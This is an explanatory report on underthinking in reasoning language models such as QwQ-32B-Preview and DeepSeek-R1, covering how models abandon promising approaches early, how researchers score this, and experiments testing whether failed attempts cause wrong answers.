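# Underthinking and premature thought-switching in reasoning language models

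## Reasoning models, thoughts and switches between them

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long reasoning before giving a final answer. This reasoning is called the trace, or chain of thought, and can run to thousands of words on a hard problem. A model underthinks when it starts an approach that could have solved the problem, drops it early, and moves on to other approaches without finishing them.

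OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Alibaba's Qwen team followed with QwQ-32B-Preview in November, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. QwQ and R1 matter most here because their full traces are public, and researchers need the full trace to see where a model changes approach. Most of what researchers know about underthinking comes from these two models and their smaller relatives, working on mathematics problems. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well behave differently.

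### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each position *t* the model takes in everything written so far, the problem included, and computes a raw score for every token *v* in its vocabulary *V*. This score is the logit, *z*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(x_t = v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_{t,v})}{\sum_{v' \in V} \exp(z_{t,v'})}$$

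If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is what "sampling" means, adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. Taking 1 off a token's logit divides the odds of that token by about 2.7. (The decoding penalty on switch words, which comes up later, works by exactly this kind of subtraction.)

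A model chooses each token partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore sample many attempts and report pass@1, the probability that a single attempt gives the right answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who introduced the term underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, computed pass@1 from 32 attempts per problem, so a problem solved in 8 of them scores 25%.

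In ordinary generation, a model cannot delete text it has written. A mistaken line stays in the context and influences every later token, so the model can recover from a bad approach only by writing a better one after it.

### Training on answers that a program can check

A model can learn to change approach without being shown how. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without first giving it human examples of good reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. R1-Zero was trained mainly with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one and usually gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, a convention set out in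 *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). DeepSeek-AI added a second reward for putting the working between prescribed tags, but neither reward assessed the reasoning itself.

To turn rewards into changes in the model, DeepSeek-AI used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 of them in the case of R1-Zero, and GRPO compares each answer's reward *r* with the average of its own group:

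$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The result, *A*, is the advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it as how much better something is than the average. If 4 of 16 answers are right, then ignoring the formatting reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 is right, it gets about +3.87, so training reinforces it much more strongly. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in answers with a negative advantage, with limits on how far the model may move in one step.

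Under an outcome reward, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a trace abandons four workable approaches and solves the problem with the fifth, the tokens that began each needless switch get as much credit as the tokens that solved the problem. If a trace ends in a wrong answer, the tokens of a good first approach are penalized as much as the tokens that abandoned it. The reward therefore doesn't identify where the model should have stayed with an approach, though training can still shape switching indirectly, because habits that more often lead to right answers get more credit over many samples.

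During training, R1-Zero's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. Its traces also grew steadily longer, and DeepSeek-AI report that they came to include more checking and more exploration of alternative approaches.

### Thoughts, switches and re-checks

In this report, a thought is a stretch of the trace that pursues one approach, and a switch is the point where the model leaves one thought for another. A model that sets up coordinates for a geometry problem, drops them and looks for similar triangles has written two thoughts with one switch between them. Researchers do not all define a thought this way. Wang and colleagues describe thoughts as intermediate steps within a solution, and their examples are changes of method, from algebraic manipulation to geometric interpretation to optimisation.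 *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a thought as an independent unit of reasoning aimed at a sub-problem or an intermediate goal, so two steps of a single plan could count as two thoughts.

A switch marker is a word or phrase that often opens a new thought, and "alternatively" is the standard example. Because a model can also write "alternatively" and then continue the same thought, Wang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each such phrase in a trace began a new one.

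"Wait" usually signals that a model is re-checking its work rather than switching to a new approach. DeepSeek-AI print part of a trace in which R1-Zero, at an intermediate stage of training, has to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and gets a fourth-degree equation. Then it writes "wait" three times, goes back to the original equation and squares both sides again, re-checking its work with the same approach. The use of "wait" in reflections rose suddenly during R1-Zero's training, but counting that as a rise in switching would confuse re-checking with changing approach.

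### Twenty-five thoughts on one problem

Wang and colleagues introduce underthinking with a response by QwQ-32B-Preview to a competition problem. The response is 7,681 tokens long and contains 25 thoughts. In the first thought, which ends after 411 tokens, the model writes that the two equations in the problem resemble ellipses centred at (0, 0) and (20, 11). Wang and colleagues point out that setting the two expressions equal is a valid way to look for points that satisfy both, but the model did not carry this through. It wrote 24 more thoughts, averaging about 300 tokens each, and finished with a guess that nothing in its working supported.

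How far was the first thought from an answer? The two centres match a problem from the 2022 AIME, which asks for the least possible value of *a* + *b* (with *a* > 4 and *b* > 1) when some point (x, y) satisfies both

$$\frac{x^2}{a^2} + \frac{y^2}{a^2-16} = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{(x-20)^2}{b^2-1} + \frac{(y-11)^2}{b^2} = 1.$$

Every point on an ellipse has the same total distance to two fixed points, the foci. The first ellipse has its foci at (−4, 0) and (4, 0), with total distance 2*a*. The second has them at (20, 10) and (20, 12), with total distance 2*b*. For a point (x, y) on both ellipses, 2*a* + 2*b* is therefore the sum of its distances to all four foci. That sum is smallest where the segment from (−4, 0) to (20, 10), of length 26, crosses the segment from (4, 0) to (20, 12), of length 20. The minimum of 2*a* + 2*b* is therefore 46, so the minimum of *a* + *b* is 23.

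Someone who has spotted the ellipses is close to the answer but still has to think of the foci and do a few lines of arithmetic. The claim that the first thought "could have" led to the answer is about a continuation that QwQ never wrote, and Wang and colleagues relied on other language models to make such judgements.

DeepSeek-R1 shows the same pattern as QwQ. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, its response to a geometry problem contains 74 thoughts of around 150 tokens each. Some of these thoughts start applying a workable geometric property but stop halfway. Others contain ordinary errors, such as confusing two points in the figure, so hasty switching is not the only problem even in a trace chosen to illustrate underthinking.

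### What the word covers

Wang and colleagues define underthinking as the tendency of reasoning models to "prematurely abandon promising lines of reasoning, leading to inadequate depth of thought". A thought is promising if it would reach the correct answer when carried through. A model may also switch between approaches because it does not understand the problem and none of its ideas would work. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from underthinking. Their underthinking score measures how much of a wrong answer comes after the first promising thought, and it is zero when there is no such thought. The peer-reviewed version, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, replaced "o1-like LLMs" in the title with "long reasoning models" but left the definition largely unchanged.

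A response can be very long and still show underthinking in this sense, as the ellipse response does. Other authors use the word to mean too little reasoning in total. The survey *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to models that write abnormally short reasoning or skip it where the problem requires it. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), a set of test problems, has an underthinking half that keeps only tasks on which a small model that reasons at length scores more than 0.1 higher than a large model that does not. A model underthinks if it does badly on these tasks, so even a model that writes no trace, and has no thoughts to switch between, can underthink on this test.

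Some papers mix the two senses. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes models that stop too early on hard questions, then explains underthinking as abandoning promising paths and being reluctant to revise first answers. Wang and colleagues also blur the distinction slightly by counting a model that writes "I give up" in the middle of its reasoning as underthinking, even though it is stopping rather than switching.

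*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), divides reasoning into proposing approaches, developing one of them and verifying the result. It classifies Wang and colleagues' finding as overthinking at the proposing stage, where a model produces many candidates and develops none of them far enough. Both names fit the ellipse trace, which is too shallow on each approach and too long as a whole. But the name affects the choice of remedy. Someone who takes underthinking to mean too little reasoning will give the model more tokens, and QwQ had already spent more than 7,000 tokens on further switches. From here on, "underthinking" has Wang and colleagues' original sense.

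Overthinking is the slightly older term. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* to mean spending far more computation than a problem needs, with minimal benefit. Many of them also worked on the underthinking paper a month later. Asked for the sum of 2 and 3, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first, 39 tokens long, already had the answer. In later solutions, the model counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals. Across three sets of school and competition problems, when QwQ or R1 reached a correct answer, its first solution already contained that answer more than 92% of the time.

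Chen and colleagues define a "solution" as a part of the response that states an answer, so most of the 25 thoughts about the ellipses would presumably not qualify. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, they found that QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest. Wang and colleagues found that the number of thoughts instead rises with the level. Overthinking thus mostly happens after the model has reached an answer, on problems it finds easy, while underthinking happens before it reaches any answer, on problems it finds hard.

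### Why a model needs to switch

Switching can be useful, because a model that never left its first approach could solve a problem only if that approach happened to be a good one. Zhang and colleagues call switching a core mechanism of long reasoning that gets a model out of unproductive work. They see the problem as switching too often and too hastily.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 30% of the approaches a model might try would work, that attempts are independent, and that the model always finishes a good approach once it starts one. It then succeeds 30% of the time with one approach and about 66% of the time with three. If it instead finishes only one in ten of the good approaches it starts, its success rate is about 52% even with 24 attempts. Switching after a real dead end improves the chance of success, but switching away from good approaches can waste most of that gain. In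 practice, attempts are not independent, and a model has no certain way to identify the good approach.

Training experiments also suggest that the ability to backtrack is valuable. Hu and colleagues survey experiments in which models gained more from reinforcement learning if they already backtracked and checked their work beforehand. Backtracking includes more than switching, since a model can return to an earlier step and keep the same approach. However, the survey also reports that reflection in trained models mostly confirms what they have already written and seldom changes the final answer.

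## How underthinking is measured

Accuracy alone cannot show underthinking. *OptimalThinkingBench*, which uses the term to mean too little total reasoning, scores its underthinking half by accuracy on 550 generated questions of 11 types and two sets of competition math problems. A model that scores badly may have dropped good approaches or never found one. To tell which, researchers have to divide the reasoning trace into thoughts, decide which abandoned thoughts would have reached the answer, and compute a score from the result.

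### Cutting the trace and judging the thoughts

Wang and colleagues first read responses from QwQ-32B-Preview and listed the expressions that signalled a change of approach. They then had Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional language model from Meta, find every such expression in each full response and judge whether it opened a new thought or was only a habit of style. They split the response only at the expressions judged to open a new thought. Because the list came from QwQ's responses, it may fit DeepSeek-R1 less well. The method also misses any switch made without such an expression, and then treats two thoughts as one.

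Two other models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, judged the thoughts. Both are smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Each judge was given the problem, the thought and the correct answer, and was prompted to check the thought, continue it to the answer if possible, and rate out of 2 its confidence that it could solve the problem from there. A thought counted as correct if at least one judge gave it a 2. "Correct" here means promising, since the thought need not contain the answer.

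To test the judges, Wang and colleagues took QwQ's responses to 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 and kept only the last thought of each. Of these, 35 were correct and 55 were wrong. They shortened the correct ones so that both groups averaged about 278 tokens and the judges couldn't tell them apart by length. The judges were right about 82.9% of the correct thoughts (29 of 35) and 81.8% of the wrong ones (45 of 55).

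This test is probably easier than the real task. A last thought usually states an answer, and a judge that has the correct answer in its prompt can compare the two. An early thought, such as the one about the ellipses, has no answer to compare, so the judge has to work out how the thought would continue. The validation set contained no thoughts of that kind.

The judges are also different models from the one being tested. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one judge, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had a pass@1 of 61.4% on AIME 2024, against 38.3% for QwQ-32B-Preview, the model under test. A stronger model that already has the answer may be able to finish a thought that QwQ could not have finished. A verdict of "correct" therefore shows that a capable solver could have reached the answer from that thought, but not that QwQ would have reached it by continuing.

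### The underthinking score

Wang and colleagues compute their score only from wrong responses:

$$\xi_{UT} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat{T}_i}{T_i}$$

*N* is the number of wrong responses, *T* is the number of tokens in a response, and *T̂* is the number of tokens through the end of the first correct thought. In the ellipse response, the first thought was correct and ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, so the score is 1 − 411/7,681, or 0.946. This means that nearly 95% of the response came after the model had found a workable approach. If a response has no correct thought, *T̂* equals *T* and the score is zero.

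A response can also score zero if the model finds a good approach only on its last try, stays with it, and makes an arithmetic error. A low average can therefore mean either that the model persists with good approaches or that it rarely finds one.

Only the length of the text after the first correct thought affects the score, not its content. Suppose two wrong responses are each 8,000 tokens long and begin with a correct 400-token thought. Both score 0.95, even if one contains no other correct thoughts and the other contains five more that the model abandons.

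Even at 82% accuracy, judging errors can substantially inflate the underthinking score, because one false acceptance early in a long trace is enough to make it high. A trace of ten equally long thoughts, none of which could lead to the correct answer, should score zero. If the judges wrongly accept each thought with a probability of 10 in 55, and their errors are independent, they have about an 87% chance of accepting at least one, and the expected score is about 0.52. Errors within one trace are probably correlated, and with perfect correlation the expected score would be about 0.16. Wang and colleagues found at least one correct thought in over 70% of wrong responses, but some of those thoughts were presumably accepted by mistake.

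### The scores of QwQ and R1

Wang and colleagues scored the models on the level-5 problems of MATH500 (MATH500-Hard), on AIME 2024 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

| Test set | QwQ-32B-Preview: accuracy | QwQ-32B-Preview: underthinking score | DeepSeek-R1: accuracy | DeepSeek-R1: underthinking score |
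|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500-Hard | 84.3% | 58.2 | 92.5% | 65.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.6% | 48.3 | 73.2% | 58.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 65.0 | 73.3% | 37.0 |

R1 is more accurate on all three sets, yet its underthinking score is higher than QwQ's on the first two and much lower on the third. Wang and colleagues suggest that R1 may write longer and less effective reasoning when it is uncertain, and that its reasoning on AIME problems stays focused even when its answer is wrong.

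The AIME figure is weak support for that reading. R1 answered 73.3% of the 30 problems correctly, which leaves only 8 wrong answers. If one of those 8 responses had scored 0.95 instead of zero, the average would have risen by about 12 points. MATH500-Hard has 134 problems, but R1's score there is based on only about 10 wrong answers. Only GPQA has a reasonable number of wrong answers, about 53 for R1 and 80 for QwQ.

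The two models' scores also come from different sets of problems. R1 solves many problems that QwQ fails, and these don't count towards R1's score. R1 is therefore scored on the problems it finds hardest, so a higher score does not show that R1 would abandon good approaches more often than QwQ on the same problem.

For their later experiments, Wang and colleagues sampled 32 responses per problem and used a weighted score:

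$$\xi_{wUT} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\xi_{UT}(s_i)$$

Here *s* is a single response, and a correct response contributes zero. On AIME 2024, the weighted score, averaged over the problems, was 40.6 for QwQ and 14.6 for R1. Much of that gap comes from their difference in accuracy. The weighted score equals the share of wrong responses multiplied by their average underthinking score, so a model can lower it by solving more problems. If wrong responses keep an average score of 60, cutting the error rate from 50% to 40% lowers the weighted score from 30 to 24.

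Dividing by the error rate removes this effect. R1 got 26.2% of its AIME responses wrong, and 14.6 divided by 0.262 is about 56. The same calculation gives about 66 for QwQ. R1 still has the lower score, but the gap shrinks from 28 points to about 10, and R1's score is now based on about 250 wrong responses instead of 8. The 37.0 in the table seems to be mostly a result of the small sample.

### Letting the model finish its own thoughts

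Researchers can also have the model under test continue from a point in its own trace, instead of using a stronger model as a judge. In *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) cut traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". After each segment, they added a sentence to the effect that the final answer had suddenly become clear, then sampled ten short completions. The share of correct completions is an estimate of how likely the model is to answer correctly if it stops there.

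An and colleagues tested two small models of 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the MATH training set. Wrong responses often contained a point from which the model had a high chance of giving the right answer. When the researchers ended the initially wrong responses at suitable points and removed unhelpful segments, accuracy on those responses rose by 15.6% for one model and 7.8% for the other. They needed the correct answers to choose the stopping points, so the results show what the models could have achieved, but the method can't be used to solve new problems. They also capped responses at 8,192 tokens, so some responses may have been wrong because they were cut off.

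This measure doesn't depend on a judge's ability, but it misses promising thoughts that still need work. For example, QwQ probably could not have given the answer 23 right after identifying the two ellipses, because its reasoning did not yet include the foci. Each probe also follows all the text written so far, so a high value may be due as much to earlier segments as to the latest one.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) applies much the same probe after every step of a fixed trace and looks for the shortest prefix that gives the highest accuracy. The method was built to measure overthinking and counts the text after that prefix as excess. If accuracy then falls, the model has moved away from an answer it could have given, but the accuracy curve alone does not show whether this is overthinking or underthinking.

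*SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the problem and a single thought, makes words such as "wait", "but" and "however" almost impossible to generate, and has the model continue to a final answer. It keeps the thought as promising only if the continuation reaches the correct answer. This method comes closest to the definition of a promising thought, since the same model carries the thought through.

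The method can still reject good thoughts. A thought may rely on results from earlier in the trace, which the model no longer sees, and the banned words include "check" and "verify", so the model has trouble correcting mistakes. Peng and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assess a sample of rejected thoughts, and it rated about 8% as potentially workable. Wrong rejections matter little when collecting training examples, as they were, but anyone using the method to estimate how common underthinking is would have to account for them.

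### Counting short thoughts

Zhang and colleagues use a simpler measure, the underthinking frequency. They cut the trace into *M* thoughts and count those shorter than *L* tokens:

$$UF_L = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\lambda_i(L), \qquad \lambda_i(L) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |T_i| < L\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *T* with a subscript is a thought, and the bars give its length in tokens. The measure can be computed without knowing the correct answer or judging whether a thought was promising. It also works on correct responses, which the underthinking score leaves out. Zhang and colleagues compared six models on AIME 2024 and found short thoughts in all of them, with the most in QwQ-32B, the successor to QwQ-32B-Preview. On MATH500, with *L* set to 100, the number of short thoughts rose with difficulty and was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

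Trace length could explain part of this. The frequency is a raw count, so a response twice as long, with the same mixture of thoughts, scores twice as high. In Zhang and colleagues' own data, the smallest model averaged 14,974 tokens per response on AIME 2024, but only 6,424 on the problems it answered correctly. (The failed-step fraction, which comes up in the next section, avoids this problem because it is a proportion.)

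The frequency also depends on the threshold *L*. If each of the 74 thoughts in R1's geometry response had exactly 150 tokens, the frequency would be 0 at *L* = 100 and 74 at *L* = 200. Zhang and colleagues' prompt for splitting the trace also treats phases such as problem analysis and verification as separate units, so a quick check of a result can count as underthinking.

A short thought may also be short for a good reason. Suppose a model has to count the ordered pairs of positive integers (x, y) that satisfy 1/x + 1/y = 1/12, and writes this invented trace:

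| Thought | Tokens | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tries x = y, which gives only one pair, and moves on |
| 2 | 70 | Considers a graph, which does not count whole-number points, and moves on |
| 3 | 80 | Looks for the smallest x + y, which is not a count, and moves on |
| 4 | 590 | Rewrites the equation as (x − 12)(y − 12) = 144, then miscounts the divisors of 144 as 14 |

The correct answer is 15, so the response is wrong. At *L* = 100, its underthinking frequency is 3. Its underthinking score is zero whether or not the judges accept the last thought. If they accept it, it ends at token 800 of 800. If they reject it because of the miscount, the response has no correct thought. The score of zero describes the response better than the frequency of 3, because the model was right to leave the first three ideas and stayed with the fourth.

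The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the model had written the factorisation in its first 160 tokens and then abandoned it for two fruitless attempts of 320 tokens each, the underthinking score would be 0.8 and the frequency would be zero. The frequency measures how finely a trace is broken up, which may accompany underthinking but can also occur without it.

### Switches without a marker

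All of these measures depend on where the trace is cut, and the simplest way to cut it is with a fixed list of words. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) uses such a list and treats a trace with no listed word as a single thought, however many approaches it contains. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) starts a new reasoning path at "wait" and "double-check" as well as "alternatively", so it counts re-checks as changes of approach. It then merges any piece that has no intermediate answer with the nearest piece that has one. Merging suits the paper's purpose of studying whether a model's internal activity reveals that an answer is correct. It would be a poor choice for measuring underthinking, because an approach that the model drops before reaching any answer would no longer appear as a separate thought.

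Zhang and colleagues also use a word list to detect switches during generation, and acknowledge that it can miss switches with no explicit marker. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a model gets stuck on angles and arcs in a regular-polygon problem, then writes "Let me think about the coordinates..." and changes method without using any of their nine marker phrases.

To catch such cases, Peng and colleagues also use entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

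$$H(P) = -\sum_{v \in V} P(v)\log P(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. With natural logarithms, the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% has an entropy of about 0.83. Peng and colleagues split the trace into steps at blank lines. They record a switch between two steps if the second begins with a marker phrase, or if entropy exceeds a threshold both at the end of the first and at the start of the second. The thresholds range from 1.3 to 2.2 depending on the model. If the logarithms are natural, an entropy of 1.3 corresponds to an even choice among three or four tokens, and 2.2 to an even choice among nine.

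They set each model's threshold using 60 of its responses, trying candidate values from low to high. For each value, they checked whether the detected boundaries were genuine changes of direction, judging the clear cases themselves and using a language model for the ambiguous ones. They kept the lowest threshold at which at least 80% of the boundaries were genuine.

This rule limits false alarms to about one in five marked boundaries on the calibration sample, but it does little to limit missed switches. A detector that marks 100 boundaries, 80 of them genuine, meets the rule whether the traces contain 90 genuine switches or 900. Entropy also may not rise when a model changes approach confidently. Because each model has its own threshold, a difference in the number of detected switches between two models may come partly from the detector.

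### Testing markers where the truth is known

In some puzzles, unlike in competition mathematics, it is possible to list every way of finishing a half-developed idea. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B on logic-grid puzzles, planning tasks and the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A language model translated each step of Qwen3-8B's reasoning trace into a formal operation. A program then built a tree of the positions reached and calculated whether a correct solution was still possible from each.

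For example, with the numbers 2, 2, 3 and 3, a model that starts with 3 + 3 = 6 can still reach 24, because 6 × 2 × 2 = 24, so abandoning that approach would be premature. Abandoning it would be justified if the model had started with 3 − 3 = 0, because 0, 2 and 2 cannot make 24.

Half of the switches that Li and colleagues found by marker words left a branch from which no solution was possible, with a range of 47% to 58% across the three tasks. Marker words also identified only a quarter of the steps at which the model abandoned a workable hypothesis or subgoal. So on these puzzles, a count of marker words includes many justified switches and misses most of the premature ones. Wang and colleagues' procedure should include fewer justified switches, because it also judges the abandoned thought, but it could still miss premature ones.

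Li and colleagues also showed individual steps to four language-processing researchers and asked whether the model was leaving an attempt that could still have worked. The researchers confirmed 27% of the steps flagged by markers and only 32% of those flagged by ARBOR. On 11 steps, about one in eight of those drawn for this question, they could not tell from the text whether the attempt could still have worked. After seeing the program's result and the path that led to the abandoned position, they settled 9 of the 11 and agreed with the program on 7.

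ARBOR's low confirmation rate is also a reason for caution about its figures. The check on each position is exact, but it relies on a language model translating the trace correctly, which it did for at least 89% of steps in a reference sample. Even on small puzzles, expert researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether an abandoned attempt could have worked. Wang and colleagues' judges had to decide the same thing about unfinished competition mathematics, so the mathematics results call for caution too.

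## Whether switching causes wrong answers

Reasoning models switch more when they get the answer wrong. Wang and colleagues found that incorrect responses used on average 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched thoughts 418% more often. A wrong response was therefore about 3.3 times as long and had about 5.2 times as many switches. Extra length doesn't fully explain the extra switches, since the models also switched about 60% more often per token when they were wrong. (This is a rough figure, because it divides one average by another.)

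Two conventional models, Qwen-Math-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, showed no significant difference in length between right and wrong answers on AIME 2024. Conventional models also do less hypothesis testing and self-correction, which are not the same as switching but can lead to it. Across seven model families, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports hypothesis testing in 22–52% of reasoning models' responses, against 4–18% for comparison models, and self-correction in 21–55%, against 3–15%.

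### Two explanations and a confound

The extra switches could come from underthinking, but Wang and colleagues also consider that the model may not understand the problem and may be trying one useless approach after another. Their judges found promising thoughts in over 70% of the wrong responses, often among the first few thoughts, which the researchers take as evidence of underthinking.

That evidence is weaker than it seems. In more than half of these responses, over 10% of the thoughts passed the judges, but the judges wrongly pass about 18% of bad thoughts, so their errors alone could produce that share. Early thoughts may also pass too easily because they often do little more than set up the problem.

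These figures also cover only wrong responses. If a model drops just as many promising thoughts in its correct responses, then dropping them would not explain why some responses are right and others wrong.

Problem difficulty also complicates the comparison. On MATH500, harder problems lead to both more thoughts and more wrong answers. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem 100 times, gets it right 90 times and always switches 3 times. It then attempts a hard problem 100 times, gets it right 20 times and always switches 15 times. Within each problem, the number of switches is unrelated to success. But across all 200 responses, the wrong ones average 13.7 switches, 164% more than the 5.2 for the right ones.

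### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem removes this confound. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of Qwen3, OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model wrote 16 traces for every GPQA Diamond question and for each of 300 problems from HARP, a collection of US mathematics competition problems in six levels of difficulty.

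For each trace, they took some measure *m* and a score *c* for correctness (1 or 0), subtracted the question's average from both, and correlated the remainders:

$$r = \mathrm{corr}\left(m_{q,i} - \bar{m}_q,\; c_{q,i} - \bar{c}_q\right)$$

Here *q* is the question and *i* is the trace. In the example with the easy and hard problems, every switch count equals its problem's average, so the subtraction leaves only zeros and the apparent link disappears. Feng and colleagues left out questions that a model always or never solved, since these don't provide both right and wrong attempts to compare.

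They compared three measures. The first was trace length. The second, the review ratio, is the share of the text that checks, restates or undoes earlier material without advancing the solution. A language model labelled the passages, and its labels matched human labels about 90% of the time.

The third measure, the failed-step fraction, comes closest to switching. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its own long reasoning turned off, converted each trace into a graph with one node per step and marked the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts:

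$$\mathrm{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of failed nodes}}{\text{number of all nodes}}$$

The earlier invented trace about 1/x + 1/y = 1/12 might have seven nodes: the problem, three abandoned ideas, the factorisation, the miscounted divisors and the answer. Its failed-step fraction would then be 3/7, or about 0.43. The miscount would not add to the fraction, because "failed" here means abandoned rather than mistaken. The fraction would also be the same if one of the abandoned ideas had been good. It therefore measures how much of the trace the model abandoned, not whether the model was right to abandon it.

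A lower failed-step fraction was associated with higher accuracy in all ten models, on both mathematics and science. Shorter traces and less review were also associated with higher accuracy in most models, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on mathematics when it reviewed more. In mathematics, the associations were clearest at the three hardest levels. On easier problems, some of the DeepSeek models did better with longer traces and more review.

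Two smaller results are relevant to underthinking. Accuracy varied little or not at all with how early the first failed step came. In mathematics, however, nearly all the models did better when the shortest path through the graph from problem to answer had more steps, which fits the idea that reaching a right answer requires following a line of reasoning to some depth.

For nine of the ten models, the 16 traces came from four temperature settings, which control how random the sampling is. A higher temperature might produce both more failed steps and more errors.

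Even comparing attempts at the same problem can't establish that switching causes errors, because a model tends to stop once it has found an answer. Suppose each approach to a problem has a 10% chance of working, and the model stops when it recognises a success or guesses wrongly after ten failures. It then solves the problem 65% of the time. Its correct traces contain 4.6 approaches on average and its wrong ones contain ten, so switching correlates strongly with error. Yet in this example failure causes the switching, and switching only helps, since the model would succeed just 10% of the time without it.

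### Choosing among 64 attempts

Feng and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether failed steps cause errors. In the first, each model wrote 64 traces per problem on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, and the researchers submitted only the answer from the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction. This raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5–13% over choosing a trace at random, though the paper's introduction gives "up to 10%". It also raised every model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review usually helped too, but by less.

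The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers or having a strong judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew the graphs, though it was the weakest of the tested models at mathematics. When it selected among its own traces, its accuracy on mathematics rose by up to 12%.

Feng and colleagues repeated the test on 180 HARP problems. When they picked the shortest Qwen traces, or those with the least review, accuracy fell to zero. They suspect that Qwen had trained on these problems, although it isn't obvious why that would make the shortest traces wrong every time.

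The paper presents the selection results as causal evidence, but selection only picks among existing traces, so it would work equally well if failed steps were just a symptom of trouble. For example, among 64 attempts by the model whose approaches each have a 10% chance of working, the attempt with the fewest abandoned approaches is almost certain to be correct, even though switching never harmed the model. The experiment shows that the failed-step fraction is useful for choosing an answer, but it doesn't establish whether failed steps cause wrong answers.

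### Deleting the failed attempts

The second experiment does change the trace. Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong HARP traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120B, and had Claude mark where each failed branch began and ended. They cut each trace off at the end of a failed branch and had the original model continue from three versions of it, with the branch left in, deleted, and replaced by a short summary. They tested the first and last failed branches separately and ran eight continuations of each version, for 11,520 in all. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the correct answer.

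| Model | Branch edited | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.89% | 29.42% | 28.14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.72% | 23.75% | 22.57% |
| gpt-oss-120B | First | 28.05% | 36.41% | 29.51% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Last | 16.50% | 27.33% | 25.22% |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. Deleting R1's last failed branch more than doubled the chance of success. The model, the problem and the earlier reasoning were the same in each comparison, so this is causal evidence that a failed attempt left in the text harms the reasoning that follows, even after the model has rejected the approach.

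It is less clear why the text does harm. For R1, summarising the failed attempt removed nearly as much of the damage as deleting it, which suggests that the detail was the problem. For gpt-oss-120B, summarising the first failed branch helped by only 1.5 points, while deleting it helped by 8.4, so even a brief mention of the failed idea was apparently enough to mislead that model.

The experiment does not show that the model should have persisted. Deletion returns the model to the point before the failed branch, where it can try anything, and no version of the experiment made it continue the abandoned approach. The results in the table are consistent with the approach being a dead end, in which case the model was right to leave it and the harm came from the text left behind, but also with the approach being workable, in which case finishing it might have been even better than deleting it.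 Testing persistence requires making the model continue the thoughts it abandoned, as Peng and colleagues did when they collected training examples.

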